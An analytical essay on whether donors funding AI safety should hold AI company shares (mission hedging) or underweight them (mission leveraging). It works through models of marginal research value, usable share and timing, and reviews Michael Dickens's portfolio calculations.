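# Is AI safety funding worth more if AI progress is fast?

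## The question and the background it needs

A donor who plans to give to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing disasters, has to keep the money somewhere until they give it. They could buy shares in the companies that build AI or make its chips, or they could buy a broad index fund, which holds a small piece of nearly every listed company. AI shares should do very well if AI advances quickly and badly if it stalls. The index fund will move less in either case.

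Suppose the donor has $1 million and thinks two futures are equally likely. In the fast-progress future, transformative AI arrives sooner than expected, the AI shares grow to $3 million and the index fund grows to $2 million. In the slow-progress future, it arrives later, the AI shares fall to $500,000 and the index fund grows to $1.5 million. Both holdings average $1.75 million, so an investor who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer one over the other. But if a dollar of safety funding does twice as much good in the fast-progress future, the AI shares do about 18% more good on average than the index fund. If a dollar does twice as much good in the slow-progress future, they do 20% less. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to realistic ones. Two donors who agree about the stock market and the odds of fast progress should still hold different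 assets if they disagree about where a dollar does more good.

### What the money buys, and who gives it

AI safety funding pays for technical research into how to make AI systems behave as intended and what goes on inside them. It also pays for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave; policy work, such as drafting standards and advising governments; and fellowships and mentoring for new researchers. The largest philanthropic funder in the field has long been Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from smaller donors. Much more money may be coming. *Contra MacAskill on saving money*, a 2026 essay on when donors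 should give, notes that many people hold wealth in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies that they have promised to donate but haven't yet. Anthropic's recent share listing brings some of those donations closer.

Those other donors matter because the donor in the example controls only the next dollar. The marginal value of money is the good that one more dollar of safety funding does, given what others already spend. Fast AI progress might be more dangerous than slow progress, but an extra dollar could still achieve little if the good projects already have funding or too little time remains to finish new ones.

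### Timelines and takeoff

"Fast" AI progress can mean a short timeline or a fast takeoff. An AI timeline is the time until AI reaches a stated level, such as fully automated AI research. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Progress can be fast in one sense and slow in the other. AI research could be fully automated in 2028, but AI might then need a decade to far surpass human researchers, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. Or full automation could come in 2040, and AI could far surpass human researchers six months later.

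The timeline determines how long a donor has to prepare. Takeoff speed determines how long the later period lasts, when AI shares have already risen sharply and donations can still make a difference. A short timeline with a slow takeoff might suit a donor who owns AI shares well. A very fast takeoff could eliminate the advantage of owning them, regardless of the year it began.

Takeoff would be fast mainly if AI sped up AI research, producing better AI that sped up research further. Some of this is already happening. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI itself probably accounts for most of the speedup. The uncertainty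 range is about 1.3 to 3 times, so the feedback loop could be speeding up research modestly or a great deal. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

### Hedging and leveraging

Mission hedging and mission leveraging both mean holding assets that pay most in the worlds where the donor thinks money does more good. A mission hedger thinks those are the worlds where the problem is worse, while a mission leverager thinks they are the worlds where it is easier to solve. (Leveraging here does not mean borrowing to invest.) If fast progress makes AI more dangerous, a hedger holds more AI shares than an ordinary investor would, and a leverager holds fewer.

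Both strategies aim to have more money in the worlds where it does more good, and both raise the expected amount of good if the donor correctly judges which worlds those are. Hedging narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes by moving money into the bad worlds, whereas leveraging widens it by moving money from the bad worlds to the good ones. Which strategy fits AI depends on whether an extra dollar does more or less good as AI progress speeds up, a condition that a formal model can state exactly.

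Money may not do more good where things are worse. Michael Dickens, who has modelled the question for AI, argues in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* that faster progress lowers the chance that researchers will finish enough safety work in time, and that this might make each extra piece of research worth less.

### Where the idea came from

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced mission hedging for charitable foundations. Roth Tran's *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down* (2019) models a foundation deciding how much to invest in a firm whose activities run against the foundation's mission. It shows that the foundation may do better by holding more of the firm's shares, rather than selling them on principle as many foundations do, because it then has more money when there is more harm to counteract.

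Hauke Hillebrandt, working from an earlier version of that paper, gave a talk on the idea at a 2017 effective altruism conference in London and wrote it up in February 2018. *Generalized 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt 2018) extends the idea from foundations to altruists of any kind, and from investments to careers and political donations. In its main example, a climate foundation invests $1 million in fossil-fuel shares. It earns $35,000 on average, compared with $50,000 from a diversified portfolio, but does more good because most of the profit comes if warming is severe, when Hillebrandt assumes a dollar achieves ten times as much. The result depends on that assumption, since with the same profits and a ratio below four, the diversified portfolio would do more good.

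Hillebrandt extended the proposal to AI. Donors worried about its risks could buy shares in big technology companies and give the profits to organisations working against those risks. The proposal requires an efficient market, in which another investor would have bought the shares anyway, so the purchase does not help the company grow. Seed money for a start-up would not meet this condition. Ideally, the companies should also be a cause of the problem, since shares that only tend to rise alongside it are a less reliable hedge. For AI, Hillebrandt thought the strategy might work especially well in a slow takeoff.

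Neither author established that a dollar of AI safety funding does more good when AI progress is faster. Dickens points out in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* that Roth Tran's result follows from assuming that a philanthropist's work becomes more cost-effective as the world gets worse. That assumption is plausible for oil and warming, at least up to a point, but whether it holds for AI is the question in dispute.

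### Three reasons to own AI shares

People who recommend AI shares to donors often have different arguments in mind, and it helps to pull them apart.

The simplest argument for buying AI shares is that they will beat the market because most investors still underestimate AI. If so, a pension fund has as much reason to buy them as a donor does, whatever the profits are for. But the donor would have to know something about these companies that the price does not yet reflect, even though professional investors follow them closely. The gains from AI would also have to reach shareholders, and competition could pass most of them on to customers instead.

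Mission hedging doesn't require such an edge over other investors. Even if the market prices AI shares perfectly, a donor gains by holding more of them if they pay off in the worlds where a dollar does more good. Dickens makes this distinction explicitly, and *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* covers only hedging AI progress, not whether AI is a good investment in general.

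Another reason to save is to own a share of the wealth after the transition, the period in which AI comes to do most economically and strategically important work. If wages become less important, ownership may decide who has a say in what happens next. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that large donors should invest now and give most of their money away once an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid AI progress, is under way. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money*, his draft suggests that a large donor might give about 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while the essay recommends 30% to 50%. One commenter on the essay attributes the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so money that can influence which one happens is still valuable even if it comes too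 late to help with survival. A donor who cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe has much less use for money that comes that late.

These arguments can conflict. If someone believes that AI shares are cheap and that a dollar does more good if progress is slow, the expected profit is a reason to buy the shares and the mission is a reason to hold back. Neither a forecast of high returns on AI shares nor a theory about who will hold power in 2050 helps settle the hedging question.

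### How fast is fast?

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

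Progress has since sped up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described a jump in the length of tasks that models can finish, from about five hours to about twelve, between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart, although the uncertainty range for the later figure was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then built a harder set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported recent models' results on it in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, those models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, and the length of such tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.

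The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Starting from a 40-hour working week in November 2026, models would reach tasks that take a person a full working year (about 2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028 at the faster rate and early in 2030 at the slower one. Neither trend has to continue, but as a rough guide, a donor deciding now could have less than two years before models reach that point if progress is fast, and more than three if it is slow.

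METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly reassuring, since the donor's problem is mostly about the rate of progress.

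The larger worry is whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design evaluations its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models are improving at this too, though. Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-based estimates of time horizons with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend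 would predict. The rate of progress on messy research work is therefore less certain than the rate on METR's checkable tasks, and the messy work probably matters more for when AI research becomes fully automated.

AI share prices already reflect the progress that the market expects, so even rapid progress may do little for them if investors expected it. A donor who holds AI shares is therefore betting that AI will progress faster than the market expects.

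### What could go wrong

AI shares could be the wrong investment even for a donor who is sure that money is needed more in fast-progress worlds, because the money may come too late. Hillebrandt saw this possibility for climate change, where fossil-fuel shares might keep rising after it was too late to do anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it more harshly for AI, in a reply to MacAskill quoted under *Contra MacAskill on saving money*. He argued that by the time the profits arrive, either the donor is dead, or humanity has already lost, or things are going well and funding is abundant. The value of an investment to the donor therefore depends on its usable share, the fraction of the payoff that the donor can turn into useful safety work before it is too late. If only a third of the money in the fast-progress world is usable in the $1 million example, the index fund is the better investment,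 even when each usable dollar does twice as much good in that world.

There may also be few good uses for the money. Every field has an absorptive capacity, which is the amount it can spend in a given period before extra dollars do much less good, and other owners of AI shares would get rich at the same time as the donor. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* gives the example of a donor whose $1 billion could be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, other donors' AI fortunes will also have grown tenfold, and the $10 billion will be about 1% of what those donors give in a year by then.

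Shareholders may also lose what they own. A share is a legal claim on a company's profits, and it has value only as long as courts, governments and the company honour it. A government that saw advanced AI as a strategic asset might tax the profits heavily or take over the companies, and an AI system outside human control would not have to pay dividends.

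## The theory: when to hedge and when to do the opposite

A dollar that a donor invests today will do different amounts of good in different futures. What matters is how likely each future is, how much the dollar has grown by then, how much of that money the donor can spend usefully in time, and how much good each usable dollar does. Multiplying the four numbers for each future, then adding up the futures, gives the expected good from holding an asset:

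expected good = sum over worlds of (probability × payoff × usable share × marginal value)

With only two worlds, the formula turns into a simple rule. Suppose AI shares and an index fund pay the same on average, and a donor moves money from the fund into the shares. The donor ends up richer in the fast world and poorer in the slow one. Because the averages match, the gain times its probability equals the loss times its probability. Call that amount d. The switch then changes the expected good by

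d × (usable share × marginal value in the fast world − usable share × marginal value in the slow world)

Since d is positive, AI shares are the better choice only if the usable share times the marginal value is higher in the fast world. In the earlier $1 million example, d is $500,000 because the shares pay $1 million more than the fund in one world and $1 million less in the other, and each world has a probability of one half.

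The odds of fast progress change the size of d but not the sign of the bracket. Two donors who put the chance of fast progress at 20% and 80% should therefore choose the same asset, as long as each expects the two assets to have the same average return. If market prices imply a 20% chance and a donor believes it is 80%, the donor will expect AI shares to beat the market, but any investor with that belief would have the same reason to buy them.

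Real futures come in more than two kinds, and Roth Tran derives the general version. Moving a little money from asset k to asset j changes the foundation's expected utility in proportion to

Cov(U, r_j − r_k) + E[U] × E[r_j − r_k]

U is the marginal value of money, r_j and r_k are the two returns, E is the average across futures, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. The first term exists only because the foundation has a mission. The second covers the difference in average returns, which any investor cares about. Roth Tran's foundation can spend all its money once it knows how bad things are, so its usable share is always 100%, but for AI, U has to include the usable share.

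The first term can justify accepting a lower average return. Suppose AI shares turn $1 into $2.50 in the fast world and $0.50 in the slow one, and the two worlds are equally likely, so the average is $1.50. If all the money is usable and a dollar does twice as much good in the fast world as in the slow one, these shares are as good as a safe asset that pays about $1.83 in both worlds. If a dollar does half as much good in the fast world, they are only as good as a safe asset that pays about $1.17.

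Neither formula includes how bad a world is. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging*, an essay on the general theory, mainly argues that returns have to move with impact per dollar, which may or may not be high in a bad world. In Roth Tran's model, two features can make money more valuable in worse worlds. First, damage can accelerate, as when losing a species' last patch of habitat matters far more than losing the first. Second, the intervention can remove a fixed fraction of the problem. For example, an anti-smoking campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

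Either feature is harder to find in AI safety research. A method for detecting deception in AI systems has to work by the time someone needs it, and faster progress mainly shortens the time available to develop one. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations".

### What one more piece of research is worth

Suppose safety succeeds if the total amount of research done before transformative AI arrives, S, reaches some unknown threshold. One more unit of research then matters only if the threshold lies between S and S + 1. If the threshold is lower, the existing research was already enough, and if it is higher, the extra unit is still not enough. The expected value of the extra unit is therefore the value of success multiplied by the probability that the threshold lies in that range, which is roughly the threshold's probability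 density at S.

Fast progress leaves less time for research, so it lowers S. Whether this makes an extra unit worth more or less depends on how large S would have been with more time. If researchers would probably have fallen short even with plenty of time, having less leaves them further from the likely thresholds and makes an extra unit worth less. If they would have finished comfortably, having less time makes an extra unit worth more, because it could now decide the outcome.

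Dickens sketches this model in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* and says it might favour leveraging, but does not trust it much. The answer depends heavily on the modeller's choice of probability distributions, and research is highly valuable only if the total is likely to land close to the exact amount required. Dickens also thinks the model conflicts with most people's view of research, as they tend to believe that an extra researcher achieves more in a neglected field.

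Dickens prefers to picture researchers drawing ideas from an urn. Any idea might be the crucial one, and researchers try the most promising first. When AI progress is fast, they make fewer draws before transformative AI arrives, so the last idea drawn is more promising than it would be if progress were slow. Someone else is also less likely to have drawn the same idea later. Both effects make an extra draw worth more when AI progress is fast, which favours hedging.

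The urn's result depends on safety needing only one crucial idea. Suppose each draw has a 10% chance of producing a crucial idea, and researchers get nine draws in the slow world and three in the fast one. If one crucial idea is enough, another draw matters only if all the earlier draws failed, so it adds about 3.9 percentage points to the chance of success in the slow world and 7.3 in the fast one. If safety needs two crucial ideas, another draw matters only if the earlier ones produced exactly one. It still adds about 3.9 points in the slow world, but only 2.4 in the fast one.

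So with the same urn, it is better to hedge when one idea is enough and to leverage when two are needed. Much of the disagreement between the two pictures is about whether safety needs one breakthrough or several pieces that only work together. Making an advanced AI system safe looks more like the second case to the extent that it requires a training method that works, a test that would detect if the method had failed, and a company willing to act on the result. But some safety work, such as finding and fixing one dangerous flaw, is valuable on its own.

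### A worked example

A simple curve shows how much the difficulty of the problem matters. Let the probability of success be

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S − c)/2))

where c is the amount of research that gives a 50% chance of success. A higher c means a harder problem. The 2 sets how uncertain the threshold is. One more unit of research raises P by about P × (1 − P)/2, the slope of the curve, which is steepest at S = c and almost flat far from it. Suppose researchers complete 9 units in the slow world and 3 in the fast one.

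| | Slow world (S = 9) | Fast world (S = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problem (c = 10): chance of success | 38% | 3% |
| Harder problem: value of one more unit | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| Easier problem (c = 4): chance of success | 92% | 38% |
| Easier problem: value of one more unit | 0.035 | 0.118 |

With the harder problem, an extra unit of research is worth about eight times as much in the slow world as in the fast one, so the donor should leverage. With the easier problem, it is worth about 3.35 times as much in the fast world, so the donor should hedge, leaving timing aside. The fast world is more dangerous in both cases.

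A donor doesn't need to know S or c to use this result. On this curve, an extra unit is worth most where the chance of success is closest to 50%, so it is worth more in the fast world than in the slow one if the chances of success in the two worlds add up to more than 100%. A donor who puts them at 90% in the slow world and 40% in the fast one has a reason to hedge, while estimates of 60% and 20% would be a reason to leverage. The same shortcut works for any threshold distribution that is symmetric around a single peak, if the problem is equally hard in both worlds and a dollar buys the same amount of research in each.

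Under the threshold model, people who fear fast AI progress because they expect safety work to fail in that case have a reason to own fewer AI shares. This contradicts the common intuition that the people most afraid of fast progress have the most reason to own them.

The answer is less clear for a donor who can't tell whether humanity faces the harder or the easier version of the problem. If the two are equally likely, an extra unit is worth 0.076 on average in the slow world and 0.066 in the fast one. This slightly favours leveraging, but plausible changes to the numbers would reverse the result.

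### Adding time to spend the money

So far, all the money has been usable in both worlds. The donor now chooses between the AI shares from before, which pay 2.5 times the original investment in the fast world and 0.5 times in the slow one, and an index fund that pays 1.5 times in both. The two worlds are equally likely.

With the easier problem and all the money usable, AI shares do about 36% more good than the index fund. But if the donor can use only a quarter of the money in the fast world, the fast world's advantage of 3.35 shrinks to 3.35 × 0.25 = 0.84. That is below 1, so AI shares do about 6% less good than the fund. They break even when about 30% of the money is usable. With the harder problem, AI shares do less than half as much good as the fund even when all the money is usable, and any delay makes them worse.

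Timing is usually a reason not to hold AI shares. Donors in the slow world have years to find good projects, so they should be able to use close to 100% of their money, while donors in the fast world may have to sell shares, choose grants and wait for results within months. A hedger therefore needs a usable dollar to do enough extra good in the fast world to make up for the money that arrives too late. A leverager could be right even when a usable dollar does more good in the fast world.

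The size of the loss depends on when the shares rise. Dickens notes that a hedger could do very well if AI progress unexpectedly accelerated while there was still time before transformative AI to spend the profits on safety work. But this requires a slow takeoff.

### The case for mission leveraging

The argument for leveraging doesn't require anyone to think that slow-progress worlds are dangerous. It requires only that money can change more in them.

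If transformative AI is two years away, its safety depends mostly on methods, people and institutions that already exist. A new grant can pay for more experiments or for engineers to apply a known method, but there isn't time to train a research leader or to base a second project on the results of a first. With fifteen years, the same grant can fund all of these. It can also fund work that is useful only once other work is finished, which matters if safety depends on several pieces of work together.

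Pessimism about the fast world strengthens the argument. Someone might think that if progress is very fast, AI developers will take few precautions whatever safety researchers discover, so the outcome will depend on whether alignment turns out to be easy. An extra dollar would then do little good in a fast world and more in a slow one, where the outcome is still open and decision-makers have time to respond to evidence.

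Leveraging can also make sense outside AI. *Mission-correlated investing*, an essay of worked examples, describes an animal welfare donor choosing between investing in meat companies and in companies that make meat alternatives. If the alternatives become cheap and popular, donations could plausibly do either less good or more. They would do less if the people who still eat meat are the hardest to persuade, in which case the donor should have hedged by owning meat companies. But success in one market may also show that the business model works and make it cheaper to promote alternatives elsewhere. Donations would then do more good, and the donor should have leveraged by owning the companies that make alternatives.

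The same essay applies the idea to patient philanthropy funds, which invest for decades before giving. Such a fund is most useful if AI timelines are long, because its money has time to grow and its managers have time to find the best use for it. A patient fund may therefore want to invest less in AI companies than an ordinary investor would.

Hedging has one apparent advantage over leveraging, which is that it narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes. A foundation large enough to affect the outcome might give up something for that. A marginal funder should care very little, because their whole fortune might change the probability of success by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point. The gap between a safe transition and a disaster stays about the same size whatever assets they hold.

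Another advantage of leveraging over hedging is that it avoids helping AI companies grow, though this effect is probably small for large listed companies. *When to diversify?* cites an estimate that each extra dollar invested in an average listed American company increases the company's size by about three cents, and less for the biggest ones.

A donor who leverages will be poorer than other investors if AI takes off. If good safety projects then turn out to be short of money, leveraging will have been a mistake, because the donor will have less to give when money is most needed.

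### What a leveraging portfolio would hold

An ordinary index fund holds AI developers and chip makers in proportion to their market value, so it already gains from fast progress. A leverager who buys one therefore doesn't have a neutral position. The easiest step is to hold a broad fund that excludes these companies, or to hold the ordinary fund and sell any separate AI shares.

Going further means looking for assets that do well when AI progress disappoints. Two possible candidates are shares in companies whose products AI threatens to replace and long-dated government bonds, though neither is a pure bet on slow progress. An AI slump that caused a recession would hurt the companies too. Very rapid growth would tend to raise interest rates and lower the price of existing bonds, so bonds should do relatively well if that growth never comes.

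The most direct method is short selling, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. In *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, Dickens shows that when money does more good as the problem eases, a donor should short the asset that follows the problem, whereas a hedger would buy it. The more closely the asset follows the problem, the larger the short position should be.

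In the two-world example, suppose a donor with $100 sells $20 of borrowed AI shares and puts $120 into the index fund, which returns 1.5 times the investment in both worlds. After returning the borrowed shares, the donor has $130 in the fast world and $170 in the slow one, compared with $150 in both from the fund alone. The average is the same, but with the harder problem the donor does about 10% more good, because more of the money is in the slow world, where research is worth eight times as much.

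In practice, short selling is risky for a charity. The potential losses have no upper limit, and a broker can demand cash during a boom, even if the boom later collapses. Borrowing the shares also costs money. Most donors who want to do the opposite of hedging would probably do better to hold a smaller proportion of AI shares than the market does, without shorting any.

### Early objections to hedging

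Several readers raised doubts about hedging in the comments on Hillebrandt's 2018 essay, and their points still hold. Kit Harris objected that it is often unclear whether an asset will rise or fall when charity becomes more cost-effective. A donor who is confident that it will rise should buy more of it, and one who is confident that it will fall should hold less. If it could go either way, the strategy offers little. Harris thought that most discussions assumed the "evil" asset would move in the right direction, and that finding a reliable relationship either way was probably most of the challenge.

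Harris was more positive about Hillebrandt's suggestions outside investing, such as taking a job in a harmful industry to gain influence later. Those suggestions work through insiders' power, so they don't depend on a share price being correlated with anything.

The case for buying AI shares depends on fast progress raising both their price and the good that a dollar does, and Harris's objection applies to each separately. Fast progress might not raise share prices if competition passed the gains on to customers. It might not raise the good a dollar does, for the reasons the threshold model gives. If fast progress has the opposite effect on one but not the other, buying AI shares provides more money when each dollar does less good.

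Another commenter, kbog, questioned the second link. Companies hedge because they need money more when business is bad, but kbog doubted that donations become much more effective when the world gets worse. Kbog guessed that they become only slightly more effective, and a rough calculation suggested that the benefit was arguably too small to worry about. A third reader pointed out that when a harmful industry grows, the problem gets bigger but may also get harder to influence, and the second effect could be larger. The same reader imagined an AI scandal that revealed the danger and pushed AI shares down, leaving donors with less money just as the public started to pay attention.

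Hillebrandt replied that a donor should invest in many AI companies to limit the damage from a scandal at any one of them, and that investors would mostly ignore scandals unrelated to how well the technology worked. Diversifying also helps because one company's share price depends heavily on whether it beats its rivals, while the donor wants to bet on how soon the industry as a whole succeeds. Holding many companies removes part of that mismatch, but it does not help with the second link. Hillebrandt acknowledged to kbog that the strategy depends on charity becoming more effective as the problem grows, and defended that assumption mainly as intuitively appealing.

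### The hedger's best reply

A hedger can answer the threshold argument by arguing that there is more than one threshold. AI safety covers many problems, including theft of AI models, misuse by criminals, and systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Some are much easier than others, and a donor doesn't have to fund the average project. If progress is fast, the donor can abandon the problems that nobody will solve in time and fund the ones that are nearly within reach.

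In the worked example, this flexibility can eliminate the leverager's eightfold advantage. Suppose the harder and easier problems both exist, are equally valuable to solve, and have had the same amount of work done on them. The donor funds the harder problem in the slow world and the easier one in the fast world, and an extra unit is worth 0.118 in both cases.

That only makes a dollar worth the same in both worlds, and hedging requires it to be worth more in the fast one. It could be worth more if it bought more research there. If AI systems can do much of the work, a dollar might pay for several times as much research as before. Any increase is enough if both problems are available to work on and all the money is usable. If only the harder problem is available, a dollar would have to buy more than eight times as much research in the fast world as in the slow one.

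The hedger can also use the urn to argue that other researchers in the slow world have more time to discover whatever the donor would have funded, so some of the donor's apparent successes would have happened anyway. And share prices respond to expectations, so AI shares could rise well before AI becomes dangerous, and a hedger who sells early might have several years to spend the profits.

I find it easy to overrate this reply.

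Selling early means missing later gains, so a hedger who wants a high usable share must accept a lower payoff in the fast world. Flexibility helps only while some worthwhile project can still finish in time. The reply is most convincing if AI stocks rise sharply while several years remain, and if safety researchers can quickly spend large sums on automated work. In a very fast takeoff, both the profits and the cheap research could come too late.

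### How large is each term?

A donor can use the two-world rule only after choosing numbers to put into it. In July 2021 Jonas Vollmer posted a small model in the comments on Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*. Under its assumption that money is ten times as useful in a short-timeline world as in a long-timeline one, an AI portfolio was worth an extra 2% of return a year. Vollmer warned that the inputs, including this tenfold ratio, had been chosen quickly and without careful thought. In the worked example above, the corresponding ratio is 3.35 for the easier problem and 0.12 for the harder one.

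*When to diversify?* offers a convenient way to see what the ratio is worth to an investor. It expresses the covariance term as a "mission-correlated return", which a donor can compare directly with a financial return:

mission-correlated return = correlation × volatility of the asset × volatility of impact per dollar

Volatility here means how much a quantity typically varies in a year, relative to its average. Suppose AI shares have a volatility of 30%, impact per dollar has a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.3. AI shares then carry a bonus of 1.8 percentage points a year. If the volatility of impact per dollar is only 5%, the bonus falls to less than half a point, which higher fees or poor diversification could easily cancel. If the correlation is −0.3, the 1.8-point bonus becomes a penalty of the same size.

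Two-world models also leave out the futures in between, a problem the same essay warns about in models with only a few scenarios. For AI, the best case for hedging may lie in those middle futures. In a moderately fast world, AI shares might triple while safety researchers still have five years to use the money. A model with only a very fast world and a slow one would leave out that case, and could make leveraging look better than it is.

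Investors can estimate the volatility of AI shares from past prices, but impact per dollar has no price history. *When to diversify?* describes current estimates of how impact per dollar will change as highly uncertain. Dickens wrote of the formulas used to represent it, "I basically made up these utility functions without any strong justification."

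## Portfolio models: what Michael Dickens's calculations show

Dickens used those functions in a 2022 model of AI hedging, *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. The main version assumes, rather than tests, that a dollar does more good when AI progress is faster. It shows how much hedgers gain if this is true, and whether the gain makes up for the ordinary investment returns they give up.

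### The donor's choice

In Dickens's model, a donor starts with half their money in a legacy asset, such as shares in the company that made them rich, and half in a diversified portfolio. Dickens chose this mix to roughly match how the effective altruism community's money is invested. The donor then sells a little of the legacy asset and buys either more of the diversified portfolio, partly with borrowed money, or a basket of AI shares. The model calculates how much each option would raise the expected good and selects the better one. Dickens modelled only the next dollar because many donors can't sell their main holding quickly, and he expected the community to need at least ten years to reach its best mix.

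AI shares are much riskier than a diversified portfolio. To compare them at equal risk, Dickens assumes the donor borrows enough to bring either investment to a volatility of 30% a year, about twice that of the world stock market. He uses two versions of the diversified portfolio. The global market portfolio mixes shares and bonds from around the world. The factor portfolio favours kinds of investments that have beaten the market, such as cheap shares and shares that have been rising.

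| | Expected return | Volatility | Expected return at 30% volatility, borrowing at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global market portfolio | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| AI hedge | 7% | 25% | 8% |

The donor can borrow heavily to invest in the global market portfolio because its returns are so steady. For every dollar of their own, they can hold about $3.33 of it, which returns 3.33 × 5% − 2.33 × 2% = 12% a year. They can hold only $1.20 of AI shares, which by the same arithmetic return 8%. So the hedge starts with a return four percentage points a year below the global market portfolio's and eleven below the factor portfolio's.

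### How much AI progress varies, and which shares follow it

In the main version of the model, the marginal value of money is proportional to

b / W^γ

where b is the level of AI progress, W is wealth, and γ is risk aversion, which sets how quickly extra money loses value as wealth grows. If AI gets 20% further than expected, a dollar does 20% more good. The hedger gains from surprises of this kind, so the result depends on how large they are and how much AI shares rise when they happen.

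Dickens estimated the size of the surprises in three ways. The revenue of American industries varied by 18% to 20% a year between 1973 and 2013. Scores on AI benchmarks varied by about 15%. Predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive gave estimates of 4% to 9%, depending on the method. The average was about 12%. The revenue data are plentiful but only loosely relevant. The forecasts are the most relevant, but Dickens had to convert dates into growth rates by taking the inverse of the years remaining. The benchmark data ended in 2019 and covered only chess until 2003.

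The correlations were disappointingly low. Across industries, the correlation between revenue and share returns averaged 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 after subtracting overall market movements. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark progress, only slightly above the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When Dickens instead measured progress by the number of parameters in AI models, both figures rose to about 0.5, and semiconductor shares still had almost no advantage. He guessed that a carefully built basket could reach 0.4 or 0.5 at most. A bank could in principle sell a contract tied directly to AI progress, but it would probably charge too much.

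### Where hedging breaks even

The hedge did worse than the factor portfolio even with optimistic inputs. Whether it beat the global market portfolio depended on the volatility and the correlation. The second column below gives the correlation that Dickens found the hedge needs to come out ahead. The last two columns come from a rough hand calculation with different values of risk aversion.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed, according to Dickens | By hand, γ = 2 | By hand, γ = 1.5 |
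|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The hand calculation starts from the four-point gap in returns. Half the donor's money is already in the global market portfolio, so the hedge makes up part of the gap by spreading the donor's risk. The covariance with the donor's existing holdings is 0.072 for more of that portfolio and 0.0585 for the hedge. Multiplying the difference by a risk aversion of 2 gives the hedge an advantage of 2.7 points a year. The remaining 1.3 points have to come from the mission-correlated return described earlier, which is the correlation times 30% times the volatility of AI progress.

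With a correlation of 0.2 and a volatility of 12%, both close to what Dickens measured, the mission-correlated return is only 0.7 points. The diversified portfolio is therefore better under typical estimates, but it would be worse if the hedge were slightly better and progress somewhat more volatile.

The post lists risk aversion as 1.5 among its main inputs but as 2 in the appendix that justifies them. The published thresholds fit 2 much better, so Dickens probably ran the model with that value. Using 2 also makes hedging look better than using 1.5 would. At 1.5, a correlation of 0.3 wouldn't be high enough to justify hedging at any volatility in the table.

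One result in the post's appendix looks wrong. Dickens tests a volatility of 51% and finds that the hedge needs a correlation of at least 0.4. But more volatile progress should make hedging easier, and the main results require a correlation of only 0.25 at a volatility of 20%.

### If wealth compounds until AGI

Dickens's second function, "compound-until-AGI", is much less favourable to hedging than the first. In it, the donor's wealth grows until AGI arrives, at an uncertain date. Each dollar spent has some chance of solving the problem of AI safety, and that chance shrinks as spending rises. Dickens found no plausible inputs for which the next dollar should go into the hedge, although with the most favourable ones the hedge was only slightly worse than the alternative. It came out ahead only with absurd inputs, such as a hedge with a volatility of 300%.

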